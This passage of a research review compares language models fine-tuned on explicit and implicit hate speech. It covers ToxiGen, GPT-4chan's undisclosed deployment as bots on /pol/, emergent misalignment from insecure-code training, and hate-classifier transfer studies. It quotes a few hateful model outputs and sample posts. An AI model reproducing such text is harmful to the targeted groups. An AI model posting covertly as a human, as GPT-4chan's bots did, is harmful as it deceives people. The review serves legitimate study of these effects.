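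The comparison within ToxiGen is fairer, because GPT-3 wrote both the harmful and the benign statements about the same groups. Hosseini and colleagues found that all 24 models they tested assigned slightly lower probability to harmful statements than to benign ones. For GPT2-XL the difference is 0.22 nats per token, or about 7% of the loss on a harmful statement. The difference may be small partly because ordinary pretraining text is already full of stereotypes. Fine-tuning on a stereotype changes a model little if the model already assigns it a high probability.

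### Text that another model wrote

ToxiGen may also be easy to predict because a language model wrote it. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated most of it with top-k decoding, which picks each token from a short list of the most likely ones, so the least likely tokens never appear.

Decent evidence suggests that language models predict each other's text more easily than human text. *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexity than people's under the smallest GPT-2. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it measured personal narratives before and after a model rewrote them. Their perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 22.8 to 17.7 when GPT-5.4 rewrote them, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are drops of 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 nats per token. If GPT-3's authorship of ToxiGen had an effect of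 that size, it would explain only a small part of the gap between ToxiGen and Jigsaw. But GPT-3 is older and wrote a different kind of text, so the effect could be larger.

Machine-written text may give a weaker training signal because models tend to predict it better, but the evidence is mixed. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) found that training data with higher perplexity tended to damage a model's other abilities more, and suggests that training a model on its own answers changes its weights less. By that reasoning, an organism trained on ToxiGen should change less than one trained on forum posts. But a low initial loss doesn't prevent useful learning: *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) found that Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B did better after training on answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 than on human ones, even though the machine-written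 answers had lower perplexity for both models.

Predictable training data may also worsen model collapse, a decline that includes narrower and more repetitive output. *Learning by Surprise* (2024) sorted documents into ten groups by perplexity and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama2-7B on each. The copies trained on the most predictable documents collapsed the most, and collapse was worse for machine-written documents than for human ones. So an implicit-hate organism trained on ToxiGen's machine-written text might repeat itself more than one trained on human tweets, and a careless reader could mistake the repetition for a strongly learned stereotype.

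None of these experiments used hateful text. It would take little compute to measure the starting model's loss on each corpus before training and report how far each loss fell afterwards. If the implicit-hate organism barely improved on its own training data, we could learn little about implicit hate from how little hostility it showed.

### What each organism might learn

If the worked example is roughly right, explicit text should mainly make a few words more likely and teach a register (the vocabulary and manner of a particular setting), while implicit text should mainly change what the model asserts about groups. These are inferences from the loss, not findings.

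| Measurement after fine-tuning | Explicit-hate organism | Implicit-hate organism |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a slur where the text refers to a group | Rises sharply | Stays close to the starting model's |
| Probability of insults in talk about other subjects | Rises | Changes little |
| Probability of a hostile claim after a group's neutral name | Rises a little | Rises more, especially for groups in the corpus |
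| Improvement on unseen hateful posts when slurs don't count towards the loss | Mostly disappears | Mostly remains |

*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) gives some support for the register part. It compared GPT-2 models with and without fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning helped most at the beginning of a document. Its proposed explanation is that a fine-tuned model is already adapted to the vocabulary and conventions of its training text, while a model without fine-tuning has to infer the kind of text from the first few words. Hateful posts and ToxiGen statements are so short that nearly every token is close to the beginning. Much of the improvement in both organisms could therefore come from learning register.

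The hostile claims need a careful measure, because a model might simply become nastier about everyone. Let $h$ be a hostile ending such as "are thieves", $g$ a sentence opening that names the target group, and $g'$ the same opening with a different group. With $\theta$ for the starting weights and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned ones, a suitable measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\theta'}(h \mid g)}{p_{\theta'}(h \mid g')} - \ln\frac{p_{\theta}(h \mid g)}{p_{\theta}(h \mid g')}.$$

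Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ending's probability starts at 1% for both groups. If it rises to 4% for both, $\Delta$ is zero and the model has become more hostile in general. If it rises to 4% for the target group and 2% for the other, $\Delta$ is 0.69 and fine-tuning has linked the claim to the target group. A large $\Delta$ on sentences without slurs would be strong evidence against the idea that an explicit-hate organism learned only words.

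### Why explicit text may teach more than slurs

To predict a slur well, a model has to learn where it is likely to appear, which means linking the word to what people say around it. The slur also helps the model predict what comes next. In the invented post "Another [SLUR] family on our street. Throw them out", the slur is a strong clue that a demand for expulsion will follow. If pretraining has already connected the slur with the neutral name of the group it targets, some of this learning may carry over to sentences that use the neutral name.

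Human-written corpora also associate groups with abuse, even without slurs. According to figures that Hartvigsen and colleagues cite, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in the Social Bias Inference Corpus are toxic. A model trained on such data can learn to predict hostile text whenever the group is mentioned. ToxiGen's benign half is meant to prevent this, but a researcher who fine-tunes only on the toxic half loses that balance.

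*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) provides indirect evidence by testing how several methods of making language models less toxic affected their perplexity on harmless tweets. With one method, PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on ordinary harmless tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. One plausible explanation is that the toxicity data behind these methods connected identity words with abuse, so removing the abuse also suppressed the words. Training on explicit hate might then strengthen the same connection, although adding a behaviour may not have the opposite effect of removing it.

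From the implicit text, a model could learn little beyond ToxiGen's style. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 26 sets of prompts, one toxic and one benign for each of the 13 groups. Each prompt was a list of example sentences for GPT-3 to imitate. GPT-3's outputs vary in length, but nearly all are single statements that name a group and contain no swearing. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes them as grammatical and polite on the surface. A model can lower its loss by learning to produce one such generalisation about a minority and stop. The control model trained on ToxiGen's benign half would also help to measure this habit.

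### The same answer after different prompts

The text before a word affects how surprising the word is to the model, so identical answers can give different training signals. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) examined this using two sets of insecure code from Betley and colleagues' earlier work. In one set, a user makes an ordinary programming request and the answer contains a security flaw. In the other, the user asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner, and the answer is identical. Betley and colleagues had found that training on the first set caused emergent misalignment, but training on the second did not.

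Giordani ran both sets through Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-weight coding assistant, before training it on either. Giordani compared the examples first by their losses on the first 64 tokens of the answer, using 6,000 examples from each set, and then by their gradients at one set of weights in the final attention layer, using 400 from each. Both comparisons used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Examples from the same set tended to be similar, while those from different sets were often unrelated or opposed, in both losses and gradients.

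Giordani takes this as a sign that the model responds to the user's intent and not only to the tokens in the answer. A simpler explanation also fits the loss result. A line of code that lets anyone overwrite a file is much less expected after a plain request to copy the file than after a request for vulnerabilities. The losses would therefore differ at those tokens even if the model represented intent only as much as it needs to predict the code.

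The opposition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Giordani subtracted column averages before comparing the examples. If two groups of equal size differ even slightly, subtracting their shared average puts their separate averages on opposite sides of zero. The invented gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a similarity of 0.98. After subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. The results show a consistent difference between the prompts, but the full updates could still point in nearly the same direction.

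Giordani calls the loss and gradient results circumstantial and accepts that structural differences between the datasets could have caused them. Giordani describes the two kinds of prompt as comparable in length, but in the paper's printed examples the educational prompts are longer and all end with the same notice. Data format can itself change how much emergent misalignment appears. Giordani repeated the gradient comparison on the base model, but all these measurements come from a single model family before any training on the two sets. Neither set contains hate speech. The experiment is still a warning for anyone who turns hateful posts into prompts and answers, because the same post might teach a model different things as a reply to "What do you think of them?" than to "Write an example for a moderation test."

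Giordani also looked for a direction shared by insecure code and harmful chat. He took the difference between the instruct and base models' final-layer activations on each dataset and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which that difference varied most. The second direction for insecure code closely matched the first for harmful answers, such as instructions for cyberbullying. When refusals replaced the harmful answers, the strongest match was between directions pointing opposite ways. Giordani concludes that one internal mechanism suppresses both kinds of bad output. But the sign of a direction from this method is arbitrary, so the reversal is weak evidence on its own. A strong match with both answers and refusals could also come from something they share, such as the questions.

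The appendix includes two datasets closer to the contrast between implicit and explicit hate. "Implicit Toxic" has answers like a claim not to judge gay people followed by a remark that they aren't normal. "Toxic QA" includes an enthusiastic offer to help attack businesses owned by a marginalised group. Giordani used both only for evaluation, never for training. These are the average log-probabilities that each model gave to whole answers, over 400 examples from each dataset:

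| Dataset | Instruct model | Base model | Instruct model after insecure-code training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Toxic | −187.1 | −115.2 | −100.9 |
| Toxic QA | −711.7 | −626.8 | −635.6 |

The instruct model's total is further from zero than the base model's by fairly similar amounts on the two datasets, 72 on Implicit Toxic and 85 on Toxic QA. These gaps are 62% and 14% of the base model's totals, and the percentages differ mainly because the Toxic QA totals are much larger. Longer answers have larger totals, so without a per-token figure the comparison can't show which kind of text the models predicted less well. Insecure-code training also raised the probability of both sets by similar amounts, 86 and 76. It raised the probability of harmless answers too, including those in TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, where the average went from −77.5 to −33.9, so the change isn't specific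 to toxic text.

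## Text generators trained on hateful text

By 2022, researchers had trained several text generators on hate speech, mostly to produce extra examples for training classifiers. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, lists some of these projects, including *HateGAN* and *Augment to Prevent*, and notes that none of the researchers released their generator. The best-known explicit-hate generator came from a YouTube channel. Others, including a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, an "anti-expert" trained on toxic Jigsaw comments, and the small model Olmo-1B trained with 4chan data, are parts of larger experiments.

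### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, a base model with six billion weights, on the archive of /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had released. He made one pass through the data, according to his model card on Hugging Face (ykilcher, *GPT-4chan*). The Next Web reports that he kept the board's thread structure, so the model could learn to answer earlier posts as well as write new ones. It's debatable whether GPT-4chan is an explicit-hate organism, since Perspective API didn't score most of the archive's posts as toxic.

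Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without telling the board's users. One bot, whose posts carried a Seychelles flag, ran for about 48 hours. Nine more bots joined it for the last 24 hours, and the ten together made over 15,000 posts that day, more than 10% of the board's total. Each bot posted about once a minute. Kilcher then modified the bots and ran them for another day, bringing the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

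Some users soon suspected a bot, while others blamed government agents. The Gradient attributes the discovery to how often the bots posted, but according to The Next Web, the biggest clue was their many replies with no text. Real users also post replies without text, but usually with an image, which the bots couldn't add. The bots probably learned to post empty replies from the archive, which keeps posts with no text but leaves out their images.

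The post counts measure how active the bots were, but not how hateful their posts were. They are also poor evidence that the posts passed for human, because people on /pol/ expect bots, as Kilcher himself said. According to The Gradient, he first planned a paper treating the run as a kind of Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, but dropped the idea.

### What people saw it write

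In his video, Kilcher gave his impression of the output. He said the model perfectly captured the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust, and could talk coherently about events that happened long after its training data ended. On the ykilcher model card, he predicts from the training data that offensive output is "very likely".

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user named KCramer describes giving the model harmless tweets to continue. Three of the four trials went badly. In one, the model responded with a single racial slur, and in another it expanded a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. KCramer reasoned that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' 30,000 posts were toxic. But four trials give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the true rate, and the bots were answering /pol/ threads, not harmless tweets.

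*Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022), an essay on the affair, cites two more reports from YouTube comments. One user typed "hi" and got a rant about illegal immigrants. Another asked how to get a girlfriend, and the model answered "by taking away the rights of women".

If these reports are accurate, GPT-4chan learned more than slurs. The answer about girlfriends contains no abusive word, and a conspiracy theory makes claims about a group, although that response and the rant may well have contained slurs too. The model also brought up Jews and immigrants after prompts that, as far as the reports show, mentioned neither. This is some evidence against the idea that an explicit-hate organism learns only vocabulary, but it isn't strong, because people tend to repeat the most striking outputs. /pol/ also contains plenty of stereotypes and coded language, so the model could have learned the hostile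 claims directly rather than from slurs.

### What Kilcher measured

Kilcher ran GPT-J and GPT-4chan on part of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a standard collection of tests. He most emphasized the result on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions in 38 categories that tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In the original tests, people answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully. On the ykilcher card, Kilcher reports that GPT-4chan did significantly better than GPT-J and GPT-3.

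The Gradient gives good reasons not to treat GPT-4chan's higher score as evidence of truthfulness. In the multiple-choice version of the test, all three models scored below random guessing, because models tend to pick up common misconceptions from their training text. Fine-tuning may have removed some of these misconceptions from GPT-4chan and made its answers more random, which would raise its score. By this reasoning, training GPT-J on random strings would raise the score even more. GPT-4chan also did better in the version where models write their own answers, but that version counts true, irrelevant answers as truthful, so a model can score well by changing the subject.

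The model card also suggests using GPT-4chan to detect toxicity. For a text $x$, the idea is to compare its probability under the two models:

$$s(x) = \ln p_{\text{GPT-4chan}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{GPT-J}}(x).$$

A positive score means that training on /pol/ made the text more likely. Kilcher calls his early results promising but gives no figures. Harmless posts in the board's slang would presumably score high too, so $s(x)$ measures resemblance to /pol/ at least as much as it measures hate. One guess is that the score would be most useful for coded hate, since GPT-4chan was trained on many terms that ordinary annotators don't know.

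Kilcher doesn't seem to have published the most useful measurement here, the share of hateful outputs from GPT-J and GPT-4chan on the same set of prompts. Other people had little time to measure this with the official release. Hugging Face first disabled the model's online demo but left the model up. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, explained in KCramer's discussion thread that testing what such a model could do was useful for the field. The site then restricted access and soon removed the model. By then, people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and copies remained elsewhere.

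Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning the deployment. But Percy Liang of Stanford, who circulated the statement with Rob Reich, accepted that there are valid scientific reasons to train a language model on toxic text, according to a post that Vee quotes.

### Later models trained on 4chan

frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a remake of GPT-4chan with more informative measurements. frzr-labs trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer base model, on over 2 million threads from a cleaned version of the same /pol/ archive, and then ran the same tests on both models. These are some of the scores, in percent:

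| Test | What the score means | Qwen 2.5 7B | Yotsuba |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | How often the model finds the more stereotyped of two sentences likelier | 66.49 | 68.87 |
| BBQ | Accuracy on questions that invite stereotyped answers | 49.32 | 47.49 |
| TruthfulQA | Share of probability given to true answers | 56.33 | 48.54 |
| MMLU | Accuracy on general knowledge | 74.25 | 72.44 |
| Minerva Math | Accuracy on maths problems | 36.30 | 27.78 |

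Scores on both stereotype tests moved in the direction expected from hateful data, but only by about two points, and frzr-labs give no margins of error. The drop on BBQ could be part of a general decline, because Yotsuba also got worse at questions unrelated to social groups. The rise on CrowS-Pairs is somewhat harder to explain this way, because a model that had merely deteriorated should drift towards 50%, where it has no preference between the sentences, and Yotsuba moved away from 50%. This is about the closest published evidence that training on /pol/ strengthens stereotypes as well as teaching the model slurs.

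frzr-labs think the fall on TruthfulQA came from exposure to conspiracy theories and satire. That may be part of it, but the maths score fell even further, and conspiracy theories are an unlikely cause of that. The contrast with GPT-4chan, whose TruthfulQA score rose, isn't necessarily a contradiction either. A drift towards random answers would raise the score of a model that starts below chance and lower the score of one that starts above it.

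frzr-labs also report that Yotsuba consistently reproduces the board's tone, slang and formatting, which is again an impression. They kept threads whose images are missing from the archive, and suspect that this makes the model's output less coherent. They published no toxicity score.

GPT4chan, without the hyphen, is now also the name of a series of models trained on quite different data. v2ray's *GPT4chan Series Release* describes an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 and a 24-billion-parameter model built on Mistral Small. Most of the training posts date from 2023, and v2ray left out some boards, including /pol/.

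This corpus is also far smaller, with 50,800 rows according to its dataset page, v2ray's *4chan*. For the smaller model, v2AI's *GPT4chan 8B* lists 4,000 training steps of 64 examples each, or 256,000 examples in total. That is about five passes through the data, whereas Kilcher made one pass through more than 3 million threads. Each prompt starts with the short name of a board, so a user can choose which board the model imitates.

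v2ray recommends 4chan as a data source for its coherent replies and "nice topics", and the release post contains no measurements of toxicity. Other boards have their share of slurs, but nobody should assume that it matches /pol/'s. A researcher who chose GPT4chan 8B as an explicit-hate organism because of its name would be studying a model trained without the board that made the original notorious. If it turned out to write little hate, that would reveal nothing about the effect of training on /pol/.

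### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model write more toxic text, so a rise in toxicity after training on hate isn't necessarily caused by the hateful content. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune six small instruct models for one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Dolly isn't meant to contain anything toxic.

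To test the models, they used 2,400 prompts. They drew 1,000 at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a large collection of text openings for testing toxicity, and chose another 1,000 from it that scored above 0.75 for severe toxicity. The other 400 were about race, gender, age and religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens after each prompt, always picking the likeliest next token, and a hate-speech classifier counted an output as toxic if it scored above 0.5. These are the shares of toxic outputs:

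| Model | Base | Instruct | Instruct after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' instruction training had lowered toxicity in all four models that have a public base version. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised it by at least 2.5 points in five of the six instruct models. In the sixth, Llama-2, toxicity fell by 0.5 points according to these figures (the paper's text gives 0.1), which is too small to count as a real change.

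Gemma-2B changed the most. Its rate of toxic outputs rose from 1.5% to 14.6% on the severely toxic prompts and from 0.5% to 3.7% on the random ones. The severely toxic prompts account for about 70% of its additional toxic outputs, so the model had mostly become more likely to continue abusive text with more abuse. A hate organism tested only on abusive prompts might show the same change for the same reason.

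Hawkins and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may have forgotten some of their safety training, in which case their toxicity should return towards the base model's rate. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B fit this well, ending within 0.6 points of their base models, but Gemma-2B ended 3.8 points above its base. Or the models may have learned something from Dolly itself, which should bring different models to a similar rate. The six did end closer together than they began, but forgetting could also explain this, because the base models' rates are fairly close together.

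Compression may also have contributed to the increase in toxicity. Five of the six Dolly-tuned models have "4bit" in their names, a format that stores weights less precisely, and none of the instruct models do. Compression probably isn't the whole explanation, because the sixth Dolly-tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini, also became more toxic.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular versions of the same models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to Hugging Face, and found that the purpose of a fine-tune was a poor guide to its effect on toxicity. Training away Llama-2's refusals raised the share of prompts that produced toxic text from 6.3% to 10.0%. In a version of Gemma-2-2B made for much the same purpose, the share rose from 0.6% to 0.8%. In a customer-support version of Gemma-2B, it rose from 1.1% to 2.4%.

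Any claim about hateful data therefore needs a harmless fine-tune beside it. Let $r_{\text{start}}$ be the rate of toxic output before fine-tuning, $r_{\text{hate}}$ the rate after training on hate, and $r_{\text{benign}}$ the rate after training on harmless text of similar length, format and amount. A before-and-after comparison gives $r_{\text{hate}} - r_{\text{start}}$, but the better estimate of what the hateful content did is

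$$r_{\text{hate}} - r_{\text{benign}}.$$

Suppose a researcher fine-tuned the instruct version of Gemma-2B on hateful posts and its rate reached 12%, an invented figure. That would be 10.9 points above the starting model and 3.2 points above the version trained on Dolly. Dolly consists of instructions and answers, so harmless forum posts would be a closer control for a model trained on /pol/.

Neither Kilcher nor frzr-labs reports a control of this kind. Both started from base models, which have much less safety training to lose, so harmless data might have changed their models less. That is only a plausible guess, because Hawkins and colleagues did not fine-tune any base models on Dolly.

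### The missing implicit-hate organisms

No text generator is known to have been fine-tuned to write posts like those in ToxiGen, the Implicit Hate Corpus or the Social Bias Inference Corpus, though one may well exist. Researchers have mainly used these corpora to train classifiers, as Hartvigsen and colleagues did with ToxiGen, or as test material, as in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*.

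A model fine-tuned to produce the implied statements that accompany the two human-written corpora would learn to explain implicit hate rather than write it. It would have to put stereotypes into words, so it might be a useful comparison, but its output would be much more direct than the posts.

One likely reason for the gap is that prompting is easier than fine-tuning. Prompting was enough to produce ToxiGen, so someone who only wants implicitly hateful text has little need to fine-tune a generator. But prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't show what training on the same sentences would do to them.

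Wen, Ke and colleagues found in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) that a model trained towards implicit toxicity can produce toxic text that classifiers often miss.

### Observed and expected behaviour

Researchers know about model organisms trained on explicit hate mainly from behaviour and anecdote, and they know hardly anything about those trained on implicit hate. The table separates observations from predictions based on the training data.

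| Behaviour | Explicit-hate organism | Implicit-hate organism |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the format and slang of its corpus | Observed in GPT-4chan and Yotsuba | Expected |
| Writes slurs after harmless prompts | Observed by users, in very few trials | Expected to be rare |
| Makes hostile claims about groups | Observed by users, in very few trials | Expected |
| Prefers stereotyped sentences more than its starting model does | Small rise in Yotsuba, with no benign control | Expected, probably more strongly |
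| Writes toxic text that classifiers miss | Expected for some coded language | Reported for a model trained towards implicit toxicity |
| Writes more hate than a copy trained on harmless text | Expected | Expected, but a classifier may not detect it |

Anecdotes will make explicit-hate organisms seem more hateful than implicit-hate ones, even if both are equally hostile, so the lack of alarming stories about implicit-hate organisms is not evidence that they are milder. GPT-4chan became notorious because anyone could immediately see what was wrong with a reply that consisted of a slur. A model trained on ToxiGen might answer the same harmless prompt with a polite generalisation about a minority, and a user who tried it four times might notice nothing worth posting about.

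Building only the missing implicit-hate organism and comparing it with the published record of GPT-4chan wouldn't work either. That record doesn't include a rate of hateful output, and GPT-4chan differs from any new model in its starting weights and amount of training data.

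## Classifiers trained on one kind of hate and tested on the other

Classifier experiments come closest to a controlled comparison of explicit and implicit training data. Researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same network on each corpus, then test every copy on every corpus. The starting weights and training procedure stay the same, so only the training corpus differs between copies.

But a classifier only has to label hate, so it can succeed while learning much less than a model trained to generate it. If every hateful post in a corpus contained a slur and no harmless post did, a classifier could score perfectly by checking for slurs. A generator also has to predict the other words, so it might have learned something about the targeted group from explicit hate even when a classifier trained on the same posts fails on implicit hate.

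### Transfer between four corpora

Proskurina and colleagues used two small models of similar size: BERT-base, which reads a whole text at once, and OPT-125M, which reads from left to right like most text generators. Their explicit corpora were HateXplain and OLID, a set of tweets labelled for offensive language. Their implicit corpora were the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC). They fine-tuned each model on each corpus for three passes and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

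The scores are macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags) into one number. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for hateful posts with the F1 for harmless ones, so a model can't score well by giving every post the same label.

A fine-tuned classifier ends in an output layer, which turns the final activations into a label. Proskurina and colleagues compared this trained layer with their simpler prototype rule. If $D_c$ is a set of $n_c$ example texts from class $c$ and $h(x)$ is the list of final-layer activations for text $x$, then

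$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{x \in D_c} h(x), \qquad s_c(x) = \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu_c}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu_c\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the prototype (mean activation) of class $c$, and $s_c(x)$ is the cosine similarity between that prototype and the text $x$. The text gets the label of the more similar prototype.

In the main experiment, the prototypes came from 500 examples per class in the training part of the corpus used for testing. In each cell of the BERT results below, the first score is for the trained output layer, calculated from the reported gains, and the second is for prototypes.

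| Fine-tuned on | HateXplain | OLID | IHC | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (explicit) | 78.0 → 77.1 | 47.0 → 67.4 | 58.2 → 61.5 | 43.4 → 71.4 |
| OLID (explicit) | 58.0 → 61.4 | 79.8 → 79.9 | 56.3 → 57.2 | 65.6 → 65.2 |
| IHC (implicit) | 58.8 → 62.5 | 51.0 → 60.8 | 73.5 → 73.8 | 64.6 → 68.6 |
| SBIC (implicit) | 50.6 → 67.3 | 69.5 → 72.8 | 54.1 → 60.7 | 82.2 → 82.4 |

The most striking case is BERT trained on HateXplain and tested on SBIC. With the trained output layer, it scores 43.4 and its accuracy is only 44%, whereas labelling every post hateful would be right about 68% of the time. With prototypes, the same network scores 71.4.

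Suppose, as an invented example, that the activations gave each text a single score, and training on HateXplain put harmless posts near 0, posts full of slurs near 10 and the cutoff at 5. If SBIC's harmless posts land near 0 and its hateful ones near 3, the output layer classifies them all as harmless. With the same activations, prototypes from SBIC would put the cutoff at 1.5, halfway between the two averages, and separate the posts perfectly.

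The activations seem to separate implicit hate better than the trained decision rule does. A model organism trained on explicit hate might therefore represent implicit hate quite well, even if its behaviour suggests otherwise.

The inference is limited because the prototypes were built from 1,000 labelled SBIC posts, while the output layer was trained on none. Those labels might also be enough to separate hateful from harmless posts in a BERT that wasn't trained on HateXplain. Proskurina and colleagues don't report prototypes from BERT before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much the training on explicit hate contributed.

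HateXplain may also be part of the problem. All three gains of more than ten points involve it, including the gain from HateXplain to OLID, even though both datasets are explicit. A classifier can do well on HateXplain partly by recognising the style of Gab, the source of most of its hateful posts, and such a classifier would label most tweets harmless. This is a guess, but it fits the accuracy on OLID, where the trained layer got 73% right and labelling every tweet harmless would get about 69%.

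Transfer from implicit to explicit hate shows the same pattern. BERT trained on SBIC scores 50.6 on HateXplain with its trained layer and 67.3 with prototypes. OPT improves from 52.0 to 68.7 on the same two datasets.

Averaging over all the pairs is more informative. When BERT is trained on one corpus and tested on another of the same kind, the trained layer averages 55.9, compared with 56.7 when one corpus is explicit and the other implicit. For OPT, the averages are 56.0 and 56.8. In these experiments, switching between explicit and implicit hate lowered scores no more than switching between corpora of the same kind, which already took more than 20 points off the score on the original corpus. This is good evidence that a bad transfer score needn't have anything to do with explicitness, but weak evidence that the two kinds of hate are similar, since there are only two corpora of each kind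 and SBIC contains plenty of swearing.

The corpora also differ in size, from about 9,000 training posts in OLID to about 35,000 in SBIC. When Proskurina and colleagues limited training to 8,000 posts per corpus, BERT's HateXplain-to-SBIC prototype score fell from 71.4 to 67.9, so size explains little of that result.

### Borrowed prototypes

Proskurina and colleagues also did the reverse, fine-tuning and testing a model on one corpus with prototypes from another, and measured how much of its usual score it kept. The OLID models kept 95% to 100% with prototypes from any of the other corpora. On average, IHC prototypes worked best, followed by those from HateXplain. The worst result came from SBIC prototypes on HateXplain.

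They conclude that prototypes from implicit and explicit hate are largely interchangeable. That holds for this use of them, but it is weaker evidence of shared representations than it seems. Suppose a model trained on HateXplain places that corpus's harmless posts at 0 and its hateful ones at 1, but places only 40% of SBIC's hateful posts and 10% of its harmless ones at 1, and the rest at 0. The SBIC prototypes, which are averages, are then 0.4 and 0.1, and the cutoff halfway between them is 0.25. That cutoff still labels every HateXplain post correctly, even though the model places most of SBIC's hateful posts with the harmless ones.

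OPT was also less reliable than BERT in these tests. On IHC and SBIC, BERT kept 96.7% of its usual score and OPT only 64.0%. On HateXplain and OLID, BERT kept 90.1% and OPT 72.4%. OPT is built like the text generators that researchers would use as model organisms, so its weaker results are probably more relevant.

### Which implicit posts the classifiers missed

Proskurina and colleagues also tested how well their models recognised harmless posts and four of IHC's types of implicit hate: grievance, incitement, stereotypes and irony. They used prototypes from IHC throughout. Recognition was lowest for incitement. Models fine-tuned on the other three corpora, including SBIC, which is itself implicit, recognised only 40% to 58% of it.

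BERT trained on HateXplain or OLID repeatedly missed posts that rally the in-group without insulting anybody, such as "White Alabama is counting on you." It also missed calls to action and posts that presented hostility as neutral or even positive. The ironic posts it missed were usually question-and-answer jokes in which the reader has to infer the insult from the punchline.

How well a detector works on an implicit-hate organism would therefore depend on the mix of types of implicit hate in the organism's corpus. A detector that works on an organism trained on ToxiGen could miss half the output of an organism trained on incitement.

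### Margins and early exits

Prototypes can also show how far a text has to travel through the network before its label is clear. Proskurina and colleagues computed a pair of prototypes at every layer. At each layer they took the margin, which is the difference between a text's similarities to the two prototypes, and stopped as soon as it reached a threshold $\delta$:

$$|s_1(x) - s_0(x)| \geq \delta,$$

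where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the similarities to the hateful and harmless prototypes.

OPT needed a larger margin for implicit text. Its macro-F1 levelled off at a threshold of about 0.05 on HateXplain and 0.125 on SBIC, although the average exit was around the tenth of twelve layers on both. At a low threshold, early predictions on SBIC were apparently wrong more often. Proskurina and colleagues suggest that hateful and harmless posts share much of their vocabulary, including the names of groups, so only small differences in meaning separate them. The two thresholds may not be directly comparable, because they come from separately fine-tuned copies of OPT and fine-tuning can change the scale of the similarities.

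They also conclude that implicit messages require more layers. The averages don't support this clearly:

| Average exit layer | HateXplain | OLID | IHC | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.8 | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| OPT | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

BERT exits latest on OLID, an explicit corpus, and OPT exits earliest on IHC, an implicit one. The averages were also bound to be similar, because the team chose each threshold to save roughly 20% of the layers. The spread of exits differs somewhat, at least for OPT. Most SBIC posts exited between the ninth and twelfth layers, while a substantial share of HateXplain posts exited earlier.

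### Classifiers trained on ToxiGen

In 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues tested how training on implicit text affects existing detectors. They fine-tuned two, HateBERT and ToxDectRoBERTa, on ToxiGen and reported AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
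|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| IHC | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen, checked by annotators | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

DynaHate consists of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier. Before the extra training, both detectors scored close to chance on it and not much better on the other datasets. These scores are AUCs, which depend only on how a classifier ranks texts, so moving the cutoff wouldn't have helped these detectors, unlike the HateXplain model.

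Training on ToxiGen improved the detectors on every test set, but far more on ToxiGen itself. Much of what they learned was apparently specific to GPT-3's statements or to the way the team prompted it. A ToxiGen-trained classifier would probably be excellent at detecting hate from an organism trained on ToxiGen but mediocre with one trained on human tweets.

### Larger models

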